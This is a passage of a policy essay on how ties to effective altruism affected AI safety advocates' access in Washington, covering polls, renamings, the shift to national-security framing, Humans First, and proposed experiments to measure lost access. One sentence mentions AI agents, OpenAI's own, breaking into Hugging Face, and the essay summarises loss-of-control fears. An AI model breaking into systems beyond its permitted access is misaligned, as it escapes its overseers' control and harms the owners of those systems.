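There are slight signs that the campaign, or Trump's opposition to regulation more generally, influenced Republicans. In the 2023 YouGov survey, three in four people in each party thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. In Politico's poll, 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 per cent of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report that mislabels the figures as the share who saw only a "moderate" risk. In the October ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats but only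 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The gap seems to be widening, but the questions differed each time, and Republicans may have been following their president on AI without having any opinion about effective altruists. To test whether the attacks changed people's views, a pollster would have to ask the same people the same question before and after they heard them.

### Who has heard of effective altruism

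The best surveys of effective altruism's reputation come from Rethink Priorities, a research group with close links to the movement. Between February and April 2025, the group showed about 5,600 American adults a list of terms and asked which they had heard of. It estimated that 12 per cent of adults would say they had heard of "effective altruism", but that 8 per cent would say the same of "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had made up.

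People who said they understood effective altruism then had to explain it in their own words. Only 1 to 2 per cent of adults could give a loose explanation, and under 1 per cent could give a clear one. An earlier analysis, *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, applied similar checks after YouGov reported much wider familiarity in 2023, and put the figure at 1 to 3 per cent. The movement was therefore still not widely known in 2023, after the FTX scandal, or in early 2025, after the OpenAI board crisis.

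Among the few people who knew about effective altruism in 2025, 65 to 70 per cent had a positive view and 20 to 28 per cent a negative one. These figures are uncertain because they come from about 56 to 112 respondents, or 1 to 2 per cent of the 5,600 surveyed. In the previous year's survey, *Pulse 2024*, 51 per cent of those who passed the stricter test were positive and 38 per cent were negative, but Rethink Priorities could not tell whether opinion had really improved since. People who had heard of FTX rated the movement lower.

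The researchers also described effective altruism to people who hadn't heard of it, and 57 per cent liked the idea while 7 per cent disliked it. Fifty per cent of Republicans were positive, compared with 67 per cent of Democrats. The description said that effective altruists use "reasoning and evidence" to do good, which few people would object to, and mentioned AI only at the end. A description by a critic, such as the Trump adviser who accused the movement of putting shrimp before families, would probably have produced a different result.

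No poll published since the attacks of September 2026 appears to have repeated these checks. Singer wrote in October that the movement had majority support among people familiar with its ideas, citing The Economist, but he gave no figure or survey date. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that "people are curious to learn about us now". He may be right, but he is more likely to hear from curious people than from those who recently concluded that the movement is a cult.

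National averages are also a poor guide to Washington. Rethink Priorities found that awareness of effective altruism was highest among people aged 25 to 45, people with high incomes and graduates of elite universities. Many congressional aides are young graduates who read Politico, so they are much more likely than a typical voter to have heard of effective altruism and to know what critics say about it.

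### Would the name change support for a policy?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures how attaching effective altruism's name to an AI policy changes support for it. A law's name can clearly affect its support. In an October 2026 Politico poll, 30 per cent of Americans supported Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill Act", but 40 per cent supported the "Working Families Tax Cuts", which is the same law, according to The Daily Beast's *Damning Poll Reveals Trump’s Desperate Hail Mary Has Failed* (2026). However, the second name advertises a tax cut, while most people would learn nothing about an AI bill from the name "effective altruism".

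A British pilot study came slightly closer by asking roughly 1,200 people to rate how much they liked "effective altruism", "global catastrophic risk reduction" and other terms on a seven-point scale, according to *Would UK respondents like "effective altruism" or "Global catastrophic risk reduction" more?*, a prediction market. Traders there leaned towards "effective altruism" as the more popular of the two. Even a confirmed result would only show whether people liked the words, and a voter may like them and still distrust a bill whose authors had a billionaire patron.

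A proper test would describe one bill, such as a requirement for independent audits, to several randomly chosen groups. One group would hear only about the bill, another that effective altruists had helped write it, and a third that a nonprofit funded by a technology billionaire had helped write it. If support were 70 per cent in the first group and 64 per cent in both of the others, the money would probably be lowering support rather than the movement's name. Reliably detecting a five-point difference would take roughly 1,500 people in each group. The experiment should also include a group that hears the administration's criticism, because the name alone may have no effect on people who don't recognise it.

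### Popular policies and access

Even strong support for regulation puts limited pressure on an individual politician. Suppose a House district has 300,000 voters, of whom 65 per cent want more regulation of AI and 6 per cent rank AI among their top two issues. That is 195,000 supporters but only 18,000 people who care a great deal about AI, some of them for reasons other than wanting regulation. If a tenth of the 18,000 would change their vote over AI, the representative risks losing 1,800 votes, or 0.6 per cent of the total. A representative in a close race might worry about that, but one in a safe seat can ignore it.

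Some Republicans did respond to voters in 2026. Less than two weeks before the midterms, iDNES.cz reported that some of the party's candidates were distancing themselves from the administration's approach to AI, especially its support for data centres. Voters can see data centres and may have to live near them, and a candidate can oppose one without advice from experts on extinction risk from AI.

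Officials can also agree with the public on AI safety and still avoid a particular group. A senator impressed by the 86 per cent support for independent standards could ask a university or an accounting firm to help draft them, and few of her voters would know or care that she had turned down a nonprofit with EA ties. For the same reason, meeting the nonprofit would have carried little risk with most voters, at least before September 2026, so fear of a hostile reporter or a primary opponent is more likely to have deterred her than public opinion.

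## Changing names and vocabulary: from existential risk to national security

Advocates who expect a reporter or a rival to use their EA ties against them have responded by changing their organisations' names, changing their arguments, or saying publicly that they are not effective altruists. A new name doesn't change who funds a group or what it asks for. A new argument may win over an official who dislikes talk of extinction, but a reporter can still trace the group's funding. Officials may also doubt an advocate who disavows the movement if her colleagues and donors belong to it.

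### Open Philanthropy's new name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives several reasons for the change, none of which is effective altruism. The organisation had worked mostly for Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, and many outsiders thought the two were the same. It now wanted to work with other donors too. People also confused it with better-known organisations, and "open" fitted less well because the staff no longer published notes on nearly every conversation with an expert.

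The wish for new donors is a credible reason for the name change. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in an essay for Coefficient Giving (2025) that donors other than Good Ventures had given over $100 million through the organisation in 2024 and more than twice as much in 2025. He also told Vox, in *One of the world’s most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), that the change was not meant to solve a problem. The leaders had discussed a new name by February 2025, nine months before David Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex", so they were not reacting to him. But Politico and Senator Cruz had already made the old name awkward for some grantees, which the leaders may also have considered.

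Critics called the name change concealment. Townhall's *The Left’s Cult of 'Effective Altruism' Will Doom America's AI Future*, an opinion column, linked it to the FTX scandal and described the result as "same donors, same ideas, same funding strategy. Only a new label." But Coefficient Giving had itself announced that its mission and its partnership with Moskovitz and Tuna would continue, which weakens the charge of concealment. The name change also came three years after FTX collapsed.

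Critics have a better complaint about the records. The organisation used to have one central database of grants, but on the new website each fund shows a selection of its grants and lists only the donors who agree to be named. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles political donors, also objected that the announcement left out a related nonprofit that Tuna had formed at the end of 2024. An official who suspects the network of hiding its money will probably care more about these gaps than about the name.

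### Governments that dropped "safety"

Two governments also renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, for reasons of their own. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February because ministers wanted it to concentrate on crime and national security threats, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, rather than bias or free speech. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained about censorship and regulation in his announcement.

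Neither government was trying to hide a tie to effective altruism. Many Republicans had come to see "safety" as a euphemism for censorship, and The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* argued that advocates say "safety" when they want to control what AI models may output. So an advocate with no EA ties also had good reason to switch to "security".

### From extinction to deterrence

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war, and mentioned no country. In March 2025 the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats advanced AI mainly as a problem between rival states and proposes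 deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness, much as a strategist might for nuclear weapons.

They call their idea of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Suppose the United States starts a crash programme to build an AI far more capable than any person. China fears that America will either dominate it permanently or lose control of the system. China can sabotage the programme with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, by bombing the data centres. If American leaders expect this, they have less to gain from starting. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and stolen models away from terrorists and hostile states, partly through export controls. Competitiveness includes making more chips at home, so that a war over Taiwan would not cut off America's supply.

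A Republican who thinks extinction is science fiction can accept most of this, because he already worries about China and biological weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors still feared losing control of AI, but a reader no longer had to share that fear to support the policies. They also opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, so they were not simply telling hawks what they wanted to hear.

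Coefficient Giving changed its emphasis too. Its August 2022 document about the policy fellowship referred to global catastrophic risks. Berger's November 2025 essay refers to "AI safety and security" and uses the older phrase once, about bioterrorism. He justifies the work with the ordinary economic argument that a company gains immediately from a more capable model, while other people bear most of the risk.

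AI safety advocates were making the security argument before the backlash, which is the best evidence that they mean it. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had "security" in its name when it opened in 2019, and Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10 million for biosecurity five months before Politico's first article on the fellowships. Many advocates fear that someone will use AI to design a virus. The Washington Examiner reported that many also share the hawks' support for limits on chip exports to China.

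The Future of Life Institute sought support from the right in a different way. In an open letter in March 2023, it asked companies to pause training the most powerful models and warned of losing control of civilisation. In 2026 it brought church leaders, union representatives and Trump supporters together in New Orleans and published the Pro-Human AI Declaration. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, the declaration emphasises concentrated power and the wellbeing of children, families and communities. Steve Bannon and several labour unions endorsed it, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that such allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

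### Disowning the movement

For years, Anthropic's leaders have denied being effective altruists. In a 2025 Wired article quoted by Curi and Caputo, Daniela Amodei said "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, an early employee, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

A post on the movement's forum, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, responded with facts anyone could check. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, sat on the trust that can exercise significant control over Anthropic. A commenter added that the page for Daniela Amodei's 2017 wedding to Holden Karnofsky described both as "excited about effective altruism".

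The post objected to the suggestion that Anthropic had no strong ties to effective altruism, and recommended saying plainly that the movement's principles motivate many of the staff. It did not insist that the Amodeis call themselves effective altruists, and their views may have changed in eight years. An employee who identified as an effective altruist agreed that the quotations were misleading on their own, but thought any public figure would struggle with a journalist looking for damaging statements.

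The denials did not convince Anthropic's critics. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, attacked the company from the left as "basically an EA organization". The Trump adviser's memo, which began circulating the following week, named both Amodeis among the people who had built the movement's network. The adviser wanted to discredit Anthropic, so he had no reason to accept its leaders' word. An undecided official might have accepted it, but there is no record of one doing so.

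Some people avoid the label for a more innocent reason. A commenter on the forum post *EA adjacency as FTX trauma* compared them to a liberal Episcopalian talking to someone who has only met Mormons. "Christian" would be accurate but give the wrong idea. Pirate Wires' hostile essay *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) instead said that FTX's collapse and other embarrassments led many effective altruists to renounce the name.

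Hendrycks has gone furthest. He published *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) on 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. It attacks utilitarianism, the view that only total wellbeing matters, and describes effective altruism as aligned with it. Hendrycks argued that a utilitarian might accept human extinction if enough blissful AIs replaced us, and that the public should therefore see the theory's influence in AI companies as "a severe insider threat", a phrase security agencies use.

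Hendrycks conceded that perhaps none of the people he named would endorse extinction. But he listed the Amodeis' personal ties to Karnofsky about two weeks before the memo did. Those ties were well known, and nothing suggests that the adviser learned of them from Hendrycks. Still, a prominent AI safety advocate had given the movement's opponents an accusation they could quote. This may help Hendrycks with officials who notice it and hurt advocates who still have such ties. The Center he runs has also taken money from the movement, receiving more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy between November 2022 and early 2024, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

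### Humans First

Humans First combined a new name, a new argument and a new messenger. Joe Allen, who covered AI for Bannon's War Room programme, told Transformer that he began discussing the group with Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of CAIS in the summer of 2025. Zhang and a colleague incorporated it in January 2026, and CAIS lent it money. It launched in March as a nonpartisan movement against the political influence of large AI companies. Alexander McCoy, who had organised events for Kamala Harris, led its left wing, and Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, led its right wing.

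Its origins drew attention almost immediately. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, reported that the founders worked at CAIS, that CAIS had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, and that the group's website did not mention the founders. Sacks shared an essay by Schachtel while about 75 people were at a Humans First meeting in a Manhattan church, and his post got over 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. CAIS replied that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better".

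In April Humans First became an openly conservative organisation with Kremer as chair, and its left wing prepared to form a separate group. Kremer told the Washington Examiner, in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), that the two sides operated too differently to share an organisation. In the view of Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, the criticism also contributed significantly to the split. Allen left because he had wanted a nonpartisan movement.

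Becoming conservative did not satisfy the critics. The Dossier took the change as a confession, arguing that nobody can change an authentic movement's ideology the way anyone can "change the wrapper on a product". Kremer answered that she had taken nothing from Moskovitz, that he had not given to CAIS for several years, and that she had not heard of effective altruism until recently. But by the summer Humans First had still not repaid the loan, and she would not say how large it was. If the group had published the amount and terms at its launch, Schachtel would have had much less to reveal.

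He was right about where the group came from but wrong to conclude that its supporters were fake. In July, more than 30 people marched in smoke and heavy rain against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey. Most of those who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name, and the local organiser had only just learned about Kremer's part in the 6 January rally. They would presumably have opposed the data centre no matter who had lent the money.

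### Did any of this restore access?

Kremer was meeting lawmakers on 22 July, four months after Sacks's post, so her known link to CAIS did not shut her out of Congress. But she had Republican connections of her own, and had been invited to the Oval Office in 2019. Republicans may have listened to her without becoming more open to CAIS itself.

Kremer's influence on policy is harder to judge. On 18 May Humans First released the letter in which more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asked the president to have the government approve the most powerful models before release. Three days later Trump declined to sign a much weaker order that would have let companies volunteer their models for testing by national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg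 had led a late campaign against it. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He later signed a reduced version, which Kremer claimed as a win, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*. But Anthropic and OpenAI had also supported voluntary testing, so she can't take all the credit.

The security argument has probably helped the cause of AI safety more than the advocates making it. Cruz and Speaker Mike Johnson both adopted parts of it without becoming friendlier to groups with EA ties. The Pentagon, the department most likely to welcome warnings about cyberattacks and China, helped lead the attack on effective altruism in September 2026, even though advocates had been using the language of national security for years.

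Whether the new vocabulary is honest emphasis or disguise depends on what a group leaves out. An advocate who discusses biological weapons with a Republican and loss of control with a Democrat is choosing subjects that interest each listener, as any lobbyist would, and she has little to fear if the two talk to each other. Humans First had more to fear because it presented itself as a movement of ordinary people while saying little about who had founded it. A reporter could make its origin look like a secret, which did more damage than the origin alone would have.

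### What the new vocabulary gives up

An argument about China can easily undermine the policies that AI safety advocates want. Suppose a law would delay each new frontier model by three months for testing. A senator who fears extinction may think the delay is worth it, but one who has learned to see AI as the weapon that will decide the next war will ask what China would do with those months. Trump gave almost the same reason for rejecting even voluntary tests.

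The new vocabulary also suits dangers from human enemies, such as terrorists or foreign spies. A law written for those dangers might make companies screen their customers and guard their models against theft without requiring them to show that they can control those models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were OpenAI's own. If national security agencies test the models, they may also keep the results secret, and outside researchers could not check them.

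Populist arguments carry a different risk. According to Transformer, AI safety advocates have long worried that everyday concerns could push existential risk out of legislation altogether. McCoy replied that people who worry about their jobs may still "believe in Skynet", the murderous AI in the Terminator films. Some do, but Allen, who helped to start Humans First, never accepted that AI would lead to collective ruin. The marchers in Kenilworth wanted to stop one building, and a developer who loses a site in New Jersey can train the same model in another state.

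## How lost access could be measured

Nobody has measured how much access AI safety advocates lost in Washington because of their EA ties, so we can't tell whether a new name or a new argument won any of it back. Offices seldom explain a refusal, so advocates have to guess the reason. An advocate who has read about the "Doomer Industrial Complex" may blame her funder when the reason was unrelated, such as the aide being on holiday.

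Some access is lost before a group asks for a meeting. A group that writes only to the 40 offices it expects to be friendly, and gets 30 meetings, has a success rate of 75 per cent. If its EA ties are the reason it never wrote to another 60 offices, that rate leaves out most of the damage. Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* that congressional offices both respond to the opinions they receive and reach out to stakeholders for more. If an office stops consulting a group, the group has no refusal to record.

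Comparing the success of groups with and without ties is also misleading, because they ask for different things. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016) describes a similar problem with studying campaign donations. Donors tend to give to politicians who agree with them, and politicians like meeting people who agree with them, so donors might get more meetings even if the money made no difference. If donors instead concentrate on politicians whose support is in doubt, their money may seem useless even if it helped. Similarly, an advocate with EA ties may do worse than one without them because she wants AI companies licensed and the other wants a research programme, or better because she visits only Democrats who are worried about AI.

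### Public records

Federal lobbying disclosures are the easiest records to get. They give a group's spending, its subjects, and the chambers and agencies it contacted, but not which congressional offices it approached or which of them refused. Furnas (2020) notes in *Outsourced Congress*, a dissertation on how congressional staff use outside information, that interest groups report more than $3 billion of lobbying a year by over 11,000 registered lobbyists, and that these numbers almost certainly understate the real activity. Disclosures can show roughly how hard a group tried, but a fall in its spending could mean that it had given up, run out of money or begun classifying its work as education.

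Witness lists are more useful because committees publish them. A researcher could calculate what share of the witnesses at all congressional hearings on AI had EA ties in each year since 2019. The share is a better measure than the number because Congress now holds many more of these hearings.

A researcher would first have to decide what counts as a tie to effective altruism, since a standard as broad as The Stanford Review's would include much of the AI safety field. The best protection against bias is to write the rules in advance and have two people apply them separately, without knowing who testified.

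Even a clear fall in the share of witnesses with EA ties could have several causes. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (Akerlof, Lemos et al., 2024) reports that Congress mostly uses scientific information to support positions it already holds, not to form new ones. A chairman who wants light rules for AI will probably invite witnesses who want them too. That would exclude most experts with EA ties even if he had never heard of their funders.

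Calendars and visitor logs show meetings that took place, not the ones an office declined. Few members of Congress publish their calendars, and the Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, though a researcher can use it to request the calendar of a federal agency official. White House visitor logs are public only if the president chooses to release them, and they leave out telephone calls. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reported that officials regularly held calls with Sam Altman and with executives at Anthropic. It also reported that David Sacks used a last-minute call to persuade Trump to drop an order on AI in May 2026.

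### Interviews and request logs

Researchers can also ask officials directly. In a structured interview, everyone gets the same questions in the same order, so the answers are easier to compare than quotations in a news article. Members of Congress and their staff will agree to such interviews. For an American University guide to science communication, researchers interviewed 22 members and 20 staff from both parties. *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes similar research on whom senior legislative staff trust and how they make decisions.

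An interviewer studying EA ties could start by asking a staffer to go through the last five AI groups that requested a meeting and explain what he did about each. She would then ask what he knew about their funding. She should not mention effective altruism at the start, because that would suggest the answer. If he raises the funding himself, that is better evidence than if he agrees, when prompted, that it bothered him.

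But staffers forget requests they ignored, and they may not know why they ignored them. An aide who disliked a proposal may remember disliking the people behind it. The people who distrust effective altruism most may also decline to be interviewed, especially if the researcher has a grant from Coefficient Giving.

It would be easier for advocates to keep a list of every request they send, with the date, the office, what they asked for, who attended, and whether anyone mentioned their funding. Akash Wasil's account of his 2023 meetings doesn't say how many requests he sent, which such a list would have shown. If ten groups, some with ties and some without, used the same form for two years, a researcher could compare how often similar requests to the same offices succeeded. The requests should also come from the same months. Wasil doubted that he could have got so many meetings on any other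 subject (Orpheus and hath), so a group that did worse a year later might have done so only because interest in the subject had fallen.

### Comparisons before and after a shock

When a sudden event damages effective altruism's reputation, researchers can do something closer to an experiment. They can compare the access that groups with ties to the movement lost after the event to the access that similar groups without ties lost. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, accounts for anything that affected both sets of groups equally, such as a recess or a general loss of interest in AI.

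In an invented example, groups with and without ties each get 40 of every 100 meetings they request from Republican offices before September 2026. Afterwards, groups with ties get 25 and groups without them get 35. Meetings fall by 15 for groups with ties and by five for the others, so the estimated effect of the ties is a loss of ten meetings per 100 requests.

This is right only if the number of meetings would otherwise have changed by the same amount for both sets of groups. The administration's campaign makes that doubtful, because its allies also used the doomer label against people with no EA ties. If the label also caused the untied groups to lose their five meetings, the tied groups lost 15 to the campaign. The tied groups could also gain meetings because of new alarm about AI, which would hide part of the damage.

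Changes in access would be hard to attribute to FTX's collapse, Politico's first articles or the OpenAI board crisis, because other events happened around the same times. FTX collapsed in November 2022, after years of steady growth for effective altruism, according to AFP. OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month, so politicians began to want advice on AI just as the movement's reputation fell. FTX's failure also removed money that would have paid for staff, and a group with fewer staff will hold fewer meetings even if every office still welcomes it. Meetings per request would therefore be a better measure than total meetings. The OpenAI board crisis came in November 2023, soon after Politico's first articles and Biden's executive order.

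September 2026 is the best documented of the three because senior officials openly attacked the movement, but warnings from AI researchers and executives that autumn could also have changed officials' views. More bad news followed in October, when three researchers said OpenAI had fired them and a recently departed leader of its safety team said the White House accord was "no substitute for hard law" (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026). Data from September to December would at least predate the January 2027 change of control in Congress.

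Better comparison groups would help with some of this. Effective altruists also fund groups that work on global health and farm animals. These groups have the EA tie but don't ask for AI rules. If they also lost access after September 2026, the movement's name would be a likely cause. Other groups want strict AI rules but have no EA ties. If only they and the EA-tied AI groups lost access, officials were probably reacting to the rules these groups wanted.

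### How staffers judge their sources

Other studies have tested how congressional staff treat information from outside organisations, but none asked about effective altruism. In a 2017 survey, Furnas asked staffers how much they trusted various sources. Staffers' own ideology explained about 23 per cent of the variation in their trust in both left-leaning and right-leaning think tanks. Their bosses' ideology explained about 1 per cent for left-leaning think tanks and 3 per cent for right-leaning ones. An advocate's reception may therefore depend more on which aide reads her email than on which member the aide works for.

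Moderate staffers trusted outside think tanks much less than Congress's own research agencies, whatever the think tank's politics. The most ideological staffers trusted think tanks that shared their views about as much as they trusted the agencies, but they trusted opposing think tanks very little. So if conservative aides have come to see EA-funded groups as part of the left, EA ties should reduce trust most among the most ideological of those aides. Moderates may distrust an EA-funded group mainly because it is an outside organisation.

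Furnas also tested whether staffers followed their bosses' views more carefully when the bosses faced close elections. He found no sign of it and concluded that staffers sincerely believed sources on their own side were better, rather than favoring them strategically. This is slight evidence against the theory that aides avoid groups with EA ties for fear of an embarrassing headline, because that fear should be strongest in vulnerable offices. However, only 66 of the staffers worked for vulnerable members, and an aide could trust a source but still not want to be seen with it.

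Survey experiments can better isolate cause and effect by randomly varying details of an imaginary situation. In *More than Mere Access*, Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2023) described a meeting request to 436 congressional staffers and varied who was asking, what they wanted and what evidence they brought. Staffers were no more likely to say they would meet a donor or a lobbyist than a constituent. But they were more willing to use the information, and to recommend action to their boss, when it came from a think tank that shared their ideology. In a second experiment, in 2019, staffers chose between imaginary policy papers, and Furnas concluded that they relied heavily on the source's ideology as well as the content.

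These results suggest that an EA tie could hurt advocates even when they get a meeting. An aide might listen politely but leave the group's memo out of his boss's briefing, and the advocate would still count the meeting as a success.

A researcher could easily adapt such a survey by changing only the group's funder. It would take little of anyone's time, and it could test requests that no real group is making. But staffers know they are in a study and may give answers that make them look good. Few would want to admit to favouring donors, for example. A field experiment avoids this problem because it measures what offices do.

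### Kalla and Broockman's experiment

In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, sought support in Congress for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked for meetings with all 191 House members of one party who had not yet co-sponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns agreed to attend.

Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into 64 sets, nearly all with three offices, matched on ideology, environmental voting record, seniority and other traits. They then chose one office in each set at random. CREDO Action's emails described the visitors as "local campaign donors" to that office and as "local constituents" to the others, but were otherwise the same. CREDO staff sent one reminder, answered questions from a prepared list of replies, and counted three weeks of silence as a refusal.

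| Who met the group | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The chief of staff or the member | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior staffer or the member | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors met somebody senior at 12 of 64 offices and constituents at seven of 127, so donors were more than three times as likely to get such a meeting. If the word "donors" had made no difference, a gap that large would have arisen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, though the numbers are small. Donors were not clearly more likely to get a meeting of any kind, since chance could easily explain the five-point gap.

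The field experiment is consistent with the later survey, in which staffers said they were as willing to meet constituents as donors. Offices in the experiment met constituents about as often as donors, but usually sent someone junior. If EA ties have a similar effect, advocates would keep most of their meetings but see fewer chiefs of staff, and a count of meetings would not show the loss. Any study of EA ties should therefore record who attended.

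The experiment could not show why donors did better. Offices might have hoped for money, or thought that donors knew or cared more about the issue. The experiment involved one liberal group, one party and one bill. It also could not show whether better access changed policy, because only nine representatives co-sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups of offices.

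### An invented experiment on EA funding

An AI safety group could try something similar by varying what it discloses about its funding. In this invented example, a nonprofit with a grant from Coefficient Giving emails congressional offices to ask for a half-hour meeting about how the government should test frontier models. A randomly chosen half of the emails add a sentence saying that the group receives money from Coefficient Giving, a funder with ties to effective altruism. The other half don't mention funding, and 40 per cent of the offices that receive them agree to meet. The group would need to calculate how many offices to email to detect a fall to 30 per cent among those told about the funding.

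The answer depends on how often the researchers are willing to be wrong. They usually set a significance level of 5 per cent, which means that if the funder made no difference, luck would produce an apparent effect only one time in 20. They also usually want 80 per cent power, which means that if the fall to 30 per cent is real, they have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. The number of offices needed in each half is then roughly

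(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 per cent significance level and the 80 per cent power. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance, and the last is the size of the fall. The group would need 706 offices in all, but Congress has only 535 members. If the group wrote to all of them, the smallest fall it could reliably detect would be about 11 points, from 40 to 29 per cent. With a fall of five points, the group would lose one meeting in eight, and the experiment would probably miss it.

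A drop in senior meetings would be even harder to detect. If 5.5 per cent of offices would normally send someone senior, as in Kalla and Broockman's constituent group, and the tie halved that rate, the experiment would need over 800 offices in each half to detect the drop. Matching similar offices beforehand, as Kalla and Broockman did, would help somewhat. The group running the experiment could also repeat it in later Congresses, but politics would have changed by then.

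As in a poll of the public, a third version naming a rich donor with no EA ties would help separate the effect of the money from the effect of the movement's name. But splitting 535 offices three ways would leave about 178 in each group and increase the smallest detectable drop to about 14 points.

### Deception and gossip

Kalla and Broockman did not have to deceive anyone, because the visitors really were donors, had agreed to let the group say so, and wanted the meetings. An experiment on EA funding should also avoid deception. A researcher who invented a nonprofit and then cancelled its meetings would waste public servants' time. If a reporter found out, they would write that effective altruists had run a secret experiment on Congress, which would hurt real advocates.

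Even an honest version of the test would leave the funder's name out of half the emails. That is normal practice, as few advocates list their grants when they ask for a meeting. But critics already accuse the network of hiding its money, so the group should name its funders on its website and answer truthfully if asked. Some offices would then look up the funder. If a quarter of the offices that weren't told the name found out, the apparent fall would shrink from ten points to 7.5, and the group would need about 620 offices in each half instead of 353.

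Gossip between offices is a worse problem. Aides share flats, sit on the same committees and forward emails. An aide whose office received the sentence about Coefficient Giving might warn a friend whose office received an email without it. If the friend then refused to meet, the refusal would be counted among the offices that weren't told, making the tie look less harmful than it is. Aides who compared the two emails might also conclude that the group hides its funding from some offices.

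The researchers could reduce gossip between offices that receive different versions by giving everyone in a cluster of neighbouring offices, such as a state delegation, the same one. But offices in a cluster tend to behave alike, so each one adds less information. With clusters of ten and a modest correlation of 0.05 between their offices, the experiment would need 45 per cent more offices, or about 512 in each half. Congress is too small for an experiment that both protects well against gossip and can detect a moderate effect.

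The group would also lose about 27 meetings if naming the funder to 267 offices reduced acceptance by ten percentage points. Few advocates will volunteer for that, though a funder that wanted the answer could compensate them. The experiment would measure only the effect of a group disclosing its own funding. An office might react much more strongly if it learned of the tie from a hostile reporter.

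### Which results would support whom

| Result | Position it would support |
|---|---|
| Naming an EA funder clearly reduces meetings, and naming another rich donor does not | The ties closed doors |
| Both funders reduce meetings equally | Rich backers put officials off, whatever their philosophy |
| Neither funder matters, even for senior meetings, but asking for licences does | The ties cost little, and officials mostly refused the policy |
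| An EA funder matters only in Republican offices | The cost depends on party |
| Progressive offices and civil rights groups avoid the EA-funded group | The ties lost allies on the left |

If an experiment with all 535 offices found no detectable difference, that would rule out a very large penalty but not one of five or even ten points, so both sides could claim to have been right.

None of these results would show whether the movement's money has helped advocates more than its name has hurt them, because every group in the experiment would already have the money. Researchers would also need to know what similar groups achieved without it. Coefficient Giving could help by confidentially sharing a list of the applicants it narrowly funded and those it narrowly rejected. If the funded groups briefed an average of 60 offices a year and the rejected ones 20, the money would seem to have helped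 far more than the label hurt. If the rejected groups found other donors and briefed 55, it would be much harder to argue that the field needed effective altruists' money.
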